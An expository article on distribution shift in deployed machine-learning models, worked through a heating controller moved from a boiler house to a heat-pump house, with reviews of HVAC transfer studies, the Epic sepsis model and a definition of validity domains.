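# Distribution shift when a trained model is deployed in a new setting

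## What changes when a trained model is moved to a new setting

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the model is later used on. Developers usually test a model on records held back from the same source as its training data. A good score on those records is evidence of how well the model will do on more data of that kind, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on data of another kind. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, and a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain.

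For example, a heating controller might be trained over one winter in a house with a gas boiler. The household lets the rooms cool at night and wants them at 20 °C by seven each morning. The controller learns how early to switch the heating on from its records of room temperature, outdoor temperature and heating activity. Its owner then moves to a house of the same size and insulation, but with a heat pump, and takes the controller along. The first house is the training setting, the conditions that the training data came from, and the second is the deployment setting, the conditions in which the controller now works. Control engineers call the physical system that a controller acts on the plant. Here the plant is the house together with its heating equipment, so the controller has a new plant even though the walls lose heat at the same rate.

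Google sells thermostats that learn in this way. Its *Learn about Early-On* describes a Nest feature that takes a few days to learn how fast a home warms up, then starts the heating up to five hours ahead of schedule and keeps adjusting its estimate. Google's *Restart or reset a Nest thermostat* lists moving house as one reason for a factory reset, which erases some or all of the stored data. The controller in the example is not reset and does not keep learning.

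### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the inputs to a model and y for the outcome it has to predict. Each setting produces pairs of x and y with some joint distribution, and the product rule of probability splits that distribution into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in deployment differs from the one in training. The joint distribution is the product of P(x), which describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), which describes how likely each outcome is when the input is x. Shifts are usually classified by which of these has changed.

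Under **covariate shift** the inputs have a different distribution, but each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes:

P_train(x) ≠ P_deploy(x), P_train(y | x) = P_deploy(y | x)

A model might be moved from one house to an identical house with an identical boiler in a colder town. Nights at −10 °C are common there and were rare in the first town, but both houses respond to such a night in the same way. The model can still fail because it learned that response only for the conditions in its training data. In *One for Many*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) moved air-conditioning controllers between the simulated summer weather of three American cities. A controller trained in Riverside, where temperatures swing widely, kept a four-zone building within its comfort bounds in Los Angeles without further training. The Los Angeles controller had an average temperature violation rate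 of 72% in Riverside.

Under **label shift** the outcomes have different frequencies, but each outcome still goes with the same distribution of inputs:

P_train(y) ≠ P_deploy(y), P_train(x | y) = P_deploy(x | y)

The label shift assumption suits problems in which the outcome produces the readings, such as fault diagnosis. *Transfer learning methodology for machine learning based fault detection and diagnostics* (Chavan, Réhault and Rist, 2023), which transfers fault detectors between the substations of a district heating network, gives the example of maintenance work that makes faults rarer. If a pattern of readings appears in 80% of faulty boilers and 5% of healthy ones, and a fifth of all boilers are faulty, Bayes' rule gives a boiler with that pattern an 80% chance of being faulty. If only 2% of boilers are faulty, the chance falls to about 25%, even though the pattern is as common as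 before within each group. Label shift therefore changes P(y | x) as well as P(y), but an engineer can correct for it with Bayes' rule once the new fault rate is known.

A second definition of label shift, used by Chavan and colleagues and in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), holds P(y | x) fixed instead of P(x | y). Under this definition, the outcome frequencies can change only when P(x) changes, so it describes a case of covariate shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, holds P(x | y) fixed, and his definition covers continuous outcomes such as temperatures as well as classes such as "faulty".

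**Concept shift** is a change in the response itself:

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_deploy(y | x)

Under concept shift, the same input leads to a different distribution of outcomes. In the move from boiler to heat pump, for example, the room, the weather and the command to heat stay the same, but the temperature an hour later is different. Some definitions also require P(x) to stay the same, including the one in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know. Few real moves would meet that condition, and the term is more useful without it. According to the same study, concept shift is perhaps the hardest of the three types of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

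How useful the old data remain depends on the kind of shift. If deployment produces only (x, y) pairs that could also have occurred in training, an engineer can weight each training record by the ratio of P_deploy(x, y) to P_train(x, y), so that the weighted records represent the new setting. Tasche makes this overlap his main assumption, which he concedes is strong, and studies shifts whose weight is a product of one function of x and one function of y. Covariate shift, label shift and any sequence of the two have that form. The heat-pump house does not meet the overlap assumption. On a freezing night in the boiler house, an hour of heating from 17 °C always ended at 20 °C, but in the heat-pump house it ends near 17.5 °C. No boiler record contains that result, so weighting the boiler records cannot produce it.

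### States, actions and what an action does

A controller acts on its surroundings, so its version of x has two parts. The state s collects what the controller can measure, here the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day. The action a is its command to the heating. The outcome is the next state s′, say the readings a quarter of an hour later, and the joint distribution becomes

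P(s, a, s′) = P(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from the results of its own actions, call the second factor the transition dynamics. Some of their work on moving controllers assumes that the two settings have the same states, actions and goals and differ only in their dynamics. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this case "off-dynamics".

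A new climate mainly changes which states occur, whereas new equipment changes what an action does. A new climate can also change an action's effect. For example, walls lose heat faster at a windier site, so if the controller has no wind gauge, the same readings and the same command now lead to a cooler room. Many moves change both the states and the effects of actions. The Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition that *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) uses as its test, runs one controller through 30 hidden scenarios that combine unfamiliar office buildings with unfamiliar weather.

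Xu and colleagues built the distinction into the controller. One neural network uses the state to choose a temperature change for each zone, and a second converts that choice into a command for the specific air conditioner. When the controller moves to a new building, the first network stays the same and the second is trained from scratch on about two weeks of data, collected there by a simple on-off controller. The design assumes that the desirable temperature changes carry over between buildings better than the effects of actions do.

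Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on which quantities the model takes as input. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, scale the heating command so that it runs from 0 to 1 in every building. A command of 1 would mean 20 kW in the boiler house and 6 kW in the heat-pump house, but the model would receive the same input for both, which is concept shift. If the input were heat output in kilowatts, the same physical relation would hold in both houses, and a long spell at 6 kW would be covariate shift, an input with few examples in the boiler data. Chavan and colleagues expect high covariate shift between substations that differ in size but share an operating principle, because flow and power are among the measured inputs, and high concept shift between substations of the same size with different operating principles. In the transportation paper, the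 traffic-light controller's input is the number of vehicles in each lane, and after a change in traffic patterns the same count can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates "sensory" anomalies, which alter the observations but not the dynamics, from "semantic" ones, which alter the dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), as when a simulator's gravity changes. Hodge and colleagues adopt this distinction and treat sensory anomalies as the counterpart of covariate shift, which is only roughly right for a faulty sensor. If a thermostat beside a radiator reads 2 °C too high, a reading of 19 °C now goes with a room at 17 °C, so what follows from that reading has changed as well.

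### The two houses in numbers

A model of the house as a single warm box is enough to put figures on the move:

C dT/dt = Q − k(T − T_out)

T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and Q the heat that the equipment delivers. C is the energy it takes to warm the house by one degree, here 5 kWh/K. The loss coefficient k is the heat that leaks out for each degree of difference between inside and outside, here 0.2 kW/K. Both houses have these values. At constant Q the room drifts towards T_eq = T_out + Q/k, the temperature at which the leak equals the supply, and the time it takes from a starting temperature T₀ to a target T* is

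t = (C/k) ln[(T_eq − T₀) / (T_eq − T*)]

where C/k is 25 hours.

Suppose a room has cooled to 17 °C overnight, the temperature outside is 0 °C, and the target is 20 °C. Cool mornings are normal, as 82% of the participants in *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) turned their heating down at night. A 20 kW boiler would eventually heat the room to 100 °C if it never shut off, and it reaches the target in 25 × ln(83/80), or about 0.9 hours. A 6 kW heat pump would eventually heat the room to 30 °C and needs 25 × ln(13/10), or about 6.6 hours, to reach the target. The boiler has a little over three times the output but is seven times as fast, because either house loses up to 4 kW of heat, leaving at least 16 kW of the boiler's output to warm the room and between 2 and 2.6 kW of the heat pump's.

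| Outside | Heat source at full power | Room tends towards | Time from 17 to 20 °C | Room after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 20 kW boiler | 100 °C | 0.9 hours | 20.0 °C (thermostat stops it) |
| 0 °C | 6 kW heat pump | 30 °C | 6.6 hours | 17.5 °C |
| −15 °C | 20 kW boiler | 85 °C | 1.1 hours | 19.7 °C |
| −15 °C | 6 kW heat pump | 15 °C | never | 16.9 °C |

In the boiler house, the controller learned to start the heating one hour early. At six on the first morning in the new house, its sensors show 17 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, values that appear many times in its training data. It switches the heating on, but at seven the room is at about 17.5 °C instead of the predicted 20 °C. The readings at six could not have revealed the problem. The first sign is the residual, the difference of about 2.5 °C between the predicted and measured temperatures, which can't be calculated until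 seven.

Cold weather alone causes a much smaller shortfall. With the old boiler and −15 °C outside, the one-hour rule leaves the room 0.3 °C below its target. With the heat pump at the same outdoor temperature, holding the room at 20 °C would take 7 kW, more than the pump can supply. Even at full power, the pump can only hold the room at 15 °C, so a room that starts at 17 °C cools, and no starting time is early enough. The validity domain of the one-hour rule, meaning the inputs for which its error stays within a stated tolerance, therefore depends on the heating system as well as on the rule.

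The gap between 20 kW and 6 kW is realistic for Britain, where the common combination boiler has to heat shower water on demand and is far more powerful than the rooms require. In *Oversizing matters*, Bennett and Elwell simulated a common 28 kW model in a typical home that needs 3.3 kW of heat under design conditions. Measurements by Bennett, Elwell and Oreszczyn on 221 such boilers suggest that most are oversized for space heating. In the simulations, a better-matched boiler left the rooms cooler when the schedule stayed the same, and longer heating periods corrected this. The effect can therefore occur without a heat pump if a smaller heat source runs on the old schedule.

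The Heat Pump Association's *What to expect when living with a heat pump* tells new owners that the equipment is not meant for a sudden boost and that they will usually leave it on around the clock. Energy Saving Trust's *Recommendations from our heat pump field trials* (2019) warns that a house with radiators may heat up more slowly.

The worked example assumes that the heat pump's output stays at 6 kW in all weather, which is too optimistic. In the equipment model of *Cost-effective Planning of Decarbonized Power-Gas Infrastructure* (2023), the maximum output falls as the air gets colder, just when the house needs more heat, and backup heating may have to fill the gap. Backup heating can also increase energy use. In *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (2015), a thermostat that starts too late triggers an electric auxiliary heater and ends up using more energy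 than if it had kept the room at one temperature throughout.

### How a controller's actions change its later inputs

The controller has no influence on the weather, but it has a great deal on the room temperature, which is one of its own inputs. For this reason the two factors of the joint distribution do not stay apart for long. *DADiff* (2026), a paper on moving controllers between settings with different dynamics, writes the frequency with which a controller meets each combination of state and action as

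ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s) π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the policy, the rule by which the controller picks an action in state s. Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s after t steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the total equal one. Pₜ(s) results from running the policy through the dynamics t times, so a change in the dynamics, which is a concept shift, also changes the mix of inputs, even if the climate and the policy stay the same.

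In the heat-pump house this takes a few hours. By nine o'clock the room has reached 18.5 °C with the heating still at full power, and it reaches 20 °C shortly after half past twelve. In the boiler house, the room was always at 20 °C by nine. The training data contain plenty of readings of 18.5 °C, some from the night as the rooms cooled and some from around half past six as they warmed up, and plenty of readings from nine in the morning, but none of 18.5 °C at nine. Nothing in training constrained what the learned rule does with that combination, so its output there is unpredictable. The change in dynamics need not be as drastic as a new heat source. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters the transition probabilities of a simulated clinical problem without making any new transition possible, and notes that even these local changes can add up over many steps to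 a real shift in which states occur.

A controller can also reach states outside its training data when the system it controls has not changed. The standard example is imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a small mistake takes the controller to a state that the expert rarely visited, where another mistake is more likely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car trained on data in which a driver who is braking was nearly always braking a moment earlier. The car learns to repeat its previous action, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

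In theory, if the learner errs with probability ε at each step, the total number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε in the worst case, compared with Tε if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, Tε is 1, while T²ε is 100, which allows an error at every step. Spencer and colleagues also show that errors grow only in proportion to TKε if the expert visited every state that the learner will visit, and the learner visits none of them more than K times as often as the expert did. They found that plain imitation did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy.

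An isolated mistake matters less in heating a house than in driving a car, because its effect fades. In the box model, if two rooms start at different temperatures and receive the same heat, the difference between them halves every 17 hours. But Raisch and colleagues point out that ordinary thermostat operation produces data from only a narrow band around the target temperature, and a small disturbance can move the house outside that band.

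Anyone who runs a model in a new setting therefore needs to know whether an input is novel compared with the training inputs, whether the stream of inputs has changed as a whole even if no single one looks odd, and whether the response has changed, so that familiar inputs lead to unfamiliar outcomes. The first two questions concern P(x) and can be answered from the inputs alone. The third concerns P(y | x), and answering it requires measured outcomes or further assumptions. In the heat-pump house at six on the first morning, the input is familiar, one reading is too few to judge a stream, and there is no outcome yet. At seven there is a residual of 2.5 °C, which either a heat pump or an open window would explain. By nine the input is novel.

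## How heating controllers and other models perform after a move

A model may do badly in a new setting because it transferred badly or because the setting is harder for any model. In the heat-pump house at −15 °C, for example, the pump at full power can hold the room at only 15 °C, which is 5 °C below the target. Even a controller trained in that house would fall short by 5 °C, so if a controller trained elsewhere does worse, only the additional shortfall is due to the move.

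### Comparing a moved model with a local one

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, turn this comparison into a number. They study climate emulators, which are machine-learning models that reproduce the results of a slow climate simulation at a much lower computing cost. Developers train emulators on the present climate and want to use them for a warmer one. To measure what the shift costs, the researchers divide the error of the moved model by the error of a model of the same design trained in the new setting:

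relative error = L(f_old, X_new) / L(f_new, X_new)

Here f_old is the model trained in the old setting, f_new is the model trained in the new one, X_new is test data from the new setting, and L is the average error. A relative error of 1 means that the two models have the same average error on X_new, and a relative error of 2 means that f_old's average error is twice f_new's.

Suppose a model of room temperature is off by 0.4 °C on average in its old house and by 1.2 °C in a new one, so its error has tripled. If a model trained in the new house is off by 1.0 °C, the first model's error relative to the second's is 1.2, and most of the increase comes from the new house being harder to predict.

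For their main experiment, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided a ten-year climate simulation into four seasons and four bands of latitude. They trained seven emulator designs, five of them top entries in a public competition, separately on each season in each band, and tested each model on the other three seasons in the same band. With three training runs per combination, this gave 336 models and 1,008 tests. Relative error tended to rise with the difference between the two seasons' inputs, whatever the region, season or design. In some tests it fell below 1, meaning that the moved model beat the local one, apparently because another season supplied better training data for certain outputs than the test season did.

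The team used seasons because real data from a future climate do not exist. To check whether a change of season is a fair substitute, they trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict monthly rainfall. They first trained on one season and tested on the opposite one, then trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better after the change of season also tended to perform better after the change of climate. A developer with a year of records from one house could run a similar test by leaving the coldest months out of training. This would only cover covariate shift, because the physics of the house is the same in every season, so it would not have revealed the problem with the heat pump.

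Relative error has two limitations in practice. Calculating it takes enough data from the new setting to train a local model, which an installer does not have on the first day. It also does not show whether the error is tolerable, because a model that is equally poor everywhere has a relative error of 1.

### Moves between seasons and climates

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, moved a temperature model between summer and winter in a simulated office. The simulator represents a real seven-zone building in Hebei, China, where a heat pump sends water to a fan unit in each zone. The building and equipment stayed the same, but the heat pump chills the water in summer and heats it in winter.

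Their model predicts the next 15 minutes from the previous 30, on the assumption that the fans keep their current setting. It is a diffusion model, a neural network that produces a forecast by removing noise from random numbers in small steps. During training, a penalty pushes the forecasts towards a heat balance for each zone:

C dT/dt = Q_zones + Q_outdoors + Q_sun + Q_people + Q_fan unit + d

This is the box model of a house with more terms. Training also sets the coefficients, so nobody has to measure the walls. A second penalty keeps the leftover term d small so that it cannot account for everything. The heat from the fan unit is proportional to the supply temperature minus the room temperature. That difference is positive in winter and negative in summer, so one equation covers both heating and cooling.

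Yang and colleagues compared the full model to a version without the heat-balance penalty and to two other learned models, MambaFormer and a variational autoencoder. The table gives each model's error in predicting room temperature as CVRMSE, the root mean square error divided by the mean measured temperature.

| Model | Trained in summer, tested in winter | Trained in winter, tested in summer |
|---|---|---|
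| ADAPT with the heat-balance penalty | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ADAPT without it | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| MambaFormer | 43.2% | 34.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 45.0% | 38.2% |

The penalty reduced the error by a little over a quarter in both directions. The gap between the diffusion model without the penalty and the other two models is much larger, so most of ADAPT's advantage over them does not come from the penalty. It may also have little to do with the change of season. Yang and colleagues do not report each model's error within its own season, so readers cannot tell whether a model transfers badly or predicts badly everywhere. The percentages appear to come from rescaled temperatures, because the root mean square error over all outputs is only 0.074. That makes them hard to convert into degrees, so they are best read as a comparison between models.

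The error also depends on the strength of the penalty. In the move from winter to summer, it was 9.6% with a weight of 0, 6.8% with 0.2 and 9.3% with 1, so raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 removed nearly all of the benefit. The researchers chose 0.2 from this comparison. This makes the winter-to-summer figure in the table somewhat optimistic, because an installer could not tune the weight on a season that has not happened yet.

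Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found a similar trade-off in emulators that predict the radiation reaching the ground. A physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers, fitted to data from June to August, kept its accuracy in other seasons better than any neural network did, but it was the least accurate model for June to August. They also built a network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies and gave each part only the inputs relevant to it. This network held up better across seasons than the other networks and was more accurate than the formula for June to August. Part of the benefit of physical knowledge can therefore come from how a model divides up the problem, even if its equations are not fixed in advance.

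Yang and colleagues tested moves between climates with a simulated two-zone data centre, placed in Stockholm and in Arizona. It mainly needs cooling, because the servers give off heat all year. The researchers paired the same type of learning controller with each prediction model. In both directions, the controller saved more energy and kept the temperature closer to its permitted range with ADAPT than with the other models. This supports the idea that better forecasts after a move lead to better control, but the comparison is again between moved models and doesn't measure how much performance was lost in the move.

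In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) compared controllers trained in other cities with controllers trained locally. They trained one controller for each of five cities (London, New York, Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore) and ran each one in all five. The controllers set the heating threshold, cooling threshold and ventilation rate of a simplified simulated building, and their reward combined comfort with energy use. The settings differed mainly in climate.

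The Beijing controller, trained on cold winters and hot summers, did slightly worse than the local controllers in London and New York, and about as well as or better than those in Hong Kong and Singapore. When Yu and colleagues added up each controller's rankings across the cities, the New York controller ranked first, followed by those from Beijing, Hong Kong, London and Singapore. They suggest that controllers from places with more variable temperatures transfer better. Five cities is a small sample, but Xu and colleagues' results for Riverside and Los Angeles fit the same pattern.

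Most of the moved controllers also beat the climate model's default settings, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the default settings for London and Singapore never turn on the air conditioning. Their cooling threshold is 380 K, or about 107 °C. In Singapore, almost any controller that cools the building would make it more comfortable than the default settings do.

### Moves between buildings

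A new building changes how fast rooms lose heat and how much heat the walls store, so it changes how room temperature responds to heating as well as the model's inputs. Frison and Gölzhäuser (2024), in *Adaptive neural network based control approach for building energy control*, tried to prepare a model for this by training it on several buildings at once. They simulated houses of different ages and states of renovation, each with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They trained the model on about 445,000 samples from seven houses and used three others for validation and testing. A neural network forecast the room temperature four hours ahead, and the controller picked the heating command with the best forecast.

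One study compared the Temporal Fusion Transformer, an established network design, with a lighter network its researchers designed. On the validation records, the Transformer was slightly better, with an average error of 0.12 °C against 0.14 °C. When the networks were used to control the heating, the Transformer's average error rose to 1.38 °C, with a worst case of 13.55 °C, while the lighter network's rose to 0.55 °C. In one of the houses, the controller using the Transformer overheated the room by up to 15.2 °C and used 22,676 kWh of electricity, compared with 9,853 kWh for the controller using the lighter network.

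Frison and Gölzhäuser attribute the difference to the training data, which came from houses where a standard heating curve set the heating from the outdoor temperature. The new controller set the heating differently, so it produced temperatures and commands that never occurred under the heating curve. The same feedback between actions and inputs occurred in the heat-pump house at nine in the morning. Because of this feedback, a test on recorded data can rank two models in the wrong order, even if the records come from new buildings.

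In all three houses, the controller with the lighter network used 11% to 15% less electricity than the standard heating curve and almost eliminated average overheating. But rooms were slightly too cold a little more often, or too cold by a little more.

Three houses cannot show how often a move fails. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, generated 6,000 simulated buildings for this kind of test, 1,000 for each of six types from single-family houses to medium-sized offices. In their main experiment on new buildings, the houses followed the statistics of the housing stock of Québec and all lay in one climate zone. The controllers had to hold a constant temperature through 90 days of winter, without any penalty for energy use. The researchers compared:

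- 100 specialists, each trained on one of the 100 test houses
- a general controller that met a new training house after every 90-day episode
- a general controller that also received five facts about the house, among them its floor area and year of construction

The specialists did best by a wide margin, though the five facts helped the general controller. Both general controllers kept most of the 100 houses close to the target temperature, but a few strayed far from it. An average would hide those few houses, which are the ones that would need a simpler, trusted fallback controller to take over.

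The specialists are a hard baseline to match because each trained for four million five-minute steps, or 38 years of heating in a single house. The general controllers trained for the same number of steps spread over many houses, so some of the gap may reflect less experience per house. No owner could collect 38 years of data before using the heating, so a specialist of this kind can only exist in simulation.

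Local training does not guarantee good control either. For eight of the houses, Taboga and colleagues trained local controllers in two seasons and divided each one's total penalty by that of a conventional controller, so a score below 1 means the local controller did better. With a constant target temperature and no energy penalty, the median score was 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. In the second case, a moved controller could match the local one and still have about three times the conventional controller's penalty. Moved controllers therefore need to be compared with a conventional controller as well as a local one.

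### Training on randomised buildings

The general controllers in Building2Building learned from many buildings, so that a new building was more likely to resemble one in the training data. Researchers call this approach domain randomisation when they deliberately vary a simulator's settings during training. With this training, some moves no longer cause a distribution shift, but the controller has to learn a harder task.

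Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, apply domain randomization to a controller called NOMAD-RL. Their simulator has 25 parameters that describe the building's walls and heat storage, its heat pump and the low-level controller that runs the pump. Every training episode uses new values for these parameters. The controller never receives the values, but it has a memory of recent measurements and can learn from them how the current building responds.

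The difficulty lies in choosing the range. If it is too narrow, the controller only learns a few buildings, and if it is too wide, training becomes unstable. Independent random values would also produce buildings that could not exist. Boitel and Zhang therefore adjust the distribution as training proceeds. They give each candidate set of parameters ξ a score:

U(ξ) = J(ξ) − λ₁ C(ξ) − λ₂ log p(ξ)

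J measures how well the current controller performs in that building. C penalizes implausible heat-pump efficiencies, poor comfort under a simple controller, and heating that runs at its limit too often. In the last term, p is the probability density of ξ under the current distribution, and the term raises the score of buildings that have been rare so far. Candidates with high scores get more weight in the next version of the distribution. As the controller improves, the distribution can spread to buildings that the controller could not handle before.

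The tests measured a cost in euros that combined energy, discomfort and the time the equipment spent at its limit. In the building with the simulator's standard values, NOMAD-RL cost 8.7% more than a similar controller trained only on that building. But in another building with different dynamics, it cost 51.4% less than that controller.

Boitel and Zhang also compared NOMAD-RL with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to predict the effects of possible actions, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then plans again. Their MPC had an exact model of the building, so it came close to the best possible result. NOMAD-RL cost 46.6% more than MPC in the building with different dynamics and 14.5% more in a building with three connected zones.

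The evidence for the gain is weak because it comes from one altered building, produced by the same 25-parameter simulator as the training buildings. This building was a new setting for the rival controller, but it was more like what NOMAD-RL had seen in training. It is not known how NOMAD-RL would perform in a building outside the randomised range or in a real one.

### Moves between kinds of heating equipment

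NOMAD-RL also adjusts the target temperature of a thermostat, and the existing low-level controller then sets how hard the heat pump runs. This should help with new equipment. Boitel and Zhang argue that buildings with different equipment behave more alike when controlled this way.

This would solve part of the problem in the two example houses, because a command of "20 °C" would mean the same thing in both, unlike "full power". But the thermostat cannot speed up the heat pump, so a controller that raised the target one hour early would still be late. It would have to detect the slow response and start earlier the next day. NOMAD-RL's memory might allow this, but its simulator always contains a heat pump, so Boitel and Zhang have not tested it on a change from a boiler.

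Physical constraints have a similar limit. The heat balance holds in both houses, but a model fitted to the boiler house would contain the boiler's output and would make the same wrong prediction as the unconstrained controller. The constraint would make the mistake easier to correct. If the room warms from 17 to 17.5 °C in an hour while it is 0 °C outside, the box model gives the heat supply as

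Q = C ΔT/Δt + k(T − T_out) ≈ 5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 17.25 ≈ 6 kW

One hour of data is enough to find the new output if the walls are unchanged and the windows are closed.

Bekal, Ghareeb and Pujari (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control*, study a change in what the controller can command, using one simulated building with a heat pump. In the first task the controller set only the heat pump's output. In the second it also set a fan and a circulation pump, and the third task repeated the first. A hypernetwork, a neural network that generates the weights of another network, supplied a model of the building for each task. A penalty discouraged it from altering the models for earlier tasks while it learned a new one.

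In the third task, the controller learned to do well within five episodes, faster than one without a model of the building. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the researchers trained the controller from scratch in every task and carried over only the model of the building. The controller with a model had also learned faster in the first task, when there was nothing to carry over, so some of its later advantage comes from having a model at all. A fair comparison would need a second controller that learns a new model for each task. In the second task, performance also dropped suddenly after a stable period, which Bekal and colleagues attribute to instability in training hypernetworks.

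The plant was the same in every task. The hypernetwork's model always received all three commands, but in the first and third tasks two of them had the simulator's default values. The distribution of states and actions, P(s, a), therefore changed between tasks, while the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which a new heat source changes, stayed the same.

Building2Building comes closer to testing a change of equipment. Taboga and colleagues trained a single controller on shops, restaurants and two sizes of office. Some of these buildings have a separate unit for each zone, while the medium-sized offices have a central system. Because the number of sensors and commands varies between buildings, the controller represents each building as a set of parts, such as zones and heating units. It processes them with a transformer, a neural network that can take any number of parts. On 20 unseen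 buildings, it beat the conventional controller in some cases. However, all the equipment types had appeared in training, so only the buildings were new. The benchmark also includes a move from small offices to medium-sized ones, which have a different type of system, but the paper gives no results for it.

The studies of indoor temperature control in this section all used simulations. The table shows what changed in each.

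| Study | What changed | Equipment | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Season in an office, climate in a data centre | Same | Other moved models |
| Yu and colleagues | Climate | Same | Local controllers and default settings |
| Frison and Gölzhäuser | Building | Always a heat pump | Standard heating curve |
| Taboga and colleagues, houses | Building | Same type | Local controllers |
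| Taboga and colleagues, shops, restaurants and offices | Building | Several types, all present in training | Conventional controller |
| Boitel and Zhang | Building and heat-pump parameters | Always a heat pump | Controller trained on one building, and MPC |
| Bekal and colleagues | Number of commands | Same | Controller without a model of the building |

None of these studies tested a controller on a kind of heating equipment that was missing from its training. Such moves have rarely been tested, and there is no figure for how much worse a controller trained in a house with a boiler would perform with a heat pump. Xu and colleagues avoided the question by retraining the equipment-specific half of their controller in each new building. For the example house, the best available estimate is still the one calculated from the box model.

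### A deployed model in hospitals

In a well-known case from medicine, hundreds of hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, had developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 listed in Epic's documents. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed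 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

Some of the drop from Epic's figures may not be due to distribution shift, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The Michigan study also had no locally trained model for comparison, so it is unclear how well any model could have done with the same records.

Epic later revised the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. If hospitals follow this advice, good results from the new version would be weak evidence that a sepsis model trained at one hospital works well at another.

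## What it means for a model to be valid for an input

The AUROC of a sepsis model summarises its performance over thousands of patients, and the average error of a heating controller summarises its performance over a winter. A doctor or householder can't tell from either figure whether to rely on the model in a particular case. Validity has to be a property of single inputs to guide that decision.

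### A definition

Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the outcome that follows, and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the result is. For a tolerance ε, the validity domain is the set

V(ε) = { x : E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x] ≤ ε }

The expectation averages the loss over every y that can follow x in the deployment setting, so it depends on P_deploy(y | x). An input x belongs to V if this average loss is at most ε.

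The one-hour rule from the boiler house shows how much this set depends on the tolerance. The rule starts the heating at six so that the room reaches 20 °C by seven. Let the loss be the shortfall at seven, and suppose the room is at 17 °C at six. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C, in the box model, the rule stays within tolerance if the outside temperature is above about −19 °C. With a tolerance of 0.1 °C, the limit is about −9 °C.

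Whether an input is in V also depends on the task. If the room has only cooled to 19 °C and it is 0 °C outside, the boiler reaches the target in 19 minutes, and the room is warm 41 minutes before anyone needs it. There is no shortfall, so the input is in V. An owner who mainly wants to save gas might instead define the loss as the minutes of early warmth and accept at most 30, in which case the same input is outside V because 41 minutes exceeds that limit.

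Third, V depends on the plant. With the 6 kW heat pump and a tolerance of 0.5 °C, a room that starts at 17 °C would reach 19.5 °C by seven only if the air outside were above 50 °C. On a 0 °C night, the rule works if the room is at least 19.1 °C at six in the heat-pump house, or at least 16.2 °C in the boiler house. The rule, loss and tolerance are the same in both houses, but P(y | x) differs, so V does too.

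An engineer can describe both houses with one set by adding the equipment's full output to x. When the room starts at 17 °C and it is 0 °C outdoors, the one-hour rule holds only if the equipment can supply about 16.2 kW, which only the boiler can do. Of that, 12.5 kW warms the room by 2.5 °C in an hour, and a little under 3.7 kW replaces the heat lost through the walls.

An average can hide rare failures. Suppose someone leaves a window open on one morning in twenty, the room is then 3 °C too cold, and on all other mornings there is no shortfall. The expected shortfall is 0.15 °C, well within a tolerance of 0.5 °C. A stricter definition limits how often the loss may exceed the tolerance:

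P(ℓ(f(x), y) > ε | x) ≤ δ

If δ is 1%, an input with the window open is outside the validity domain. The average is probably good enough when a failure only means a cold bedroom, but the second form is safer when a single failure can injure someone.

### Specified, sampled and handled well

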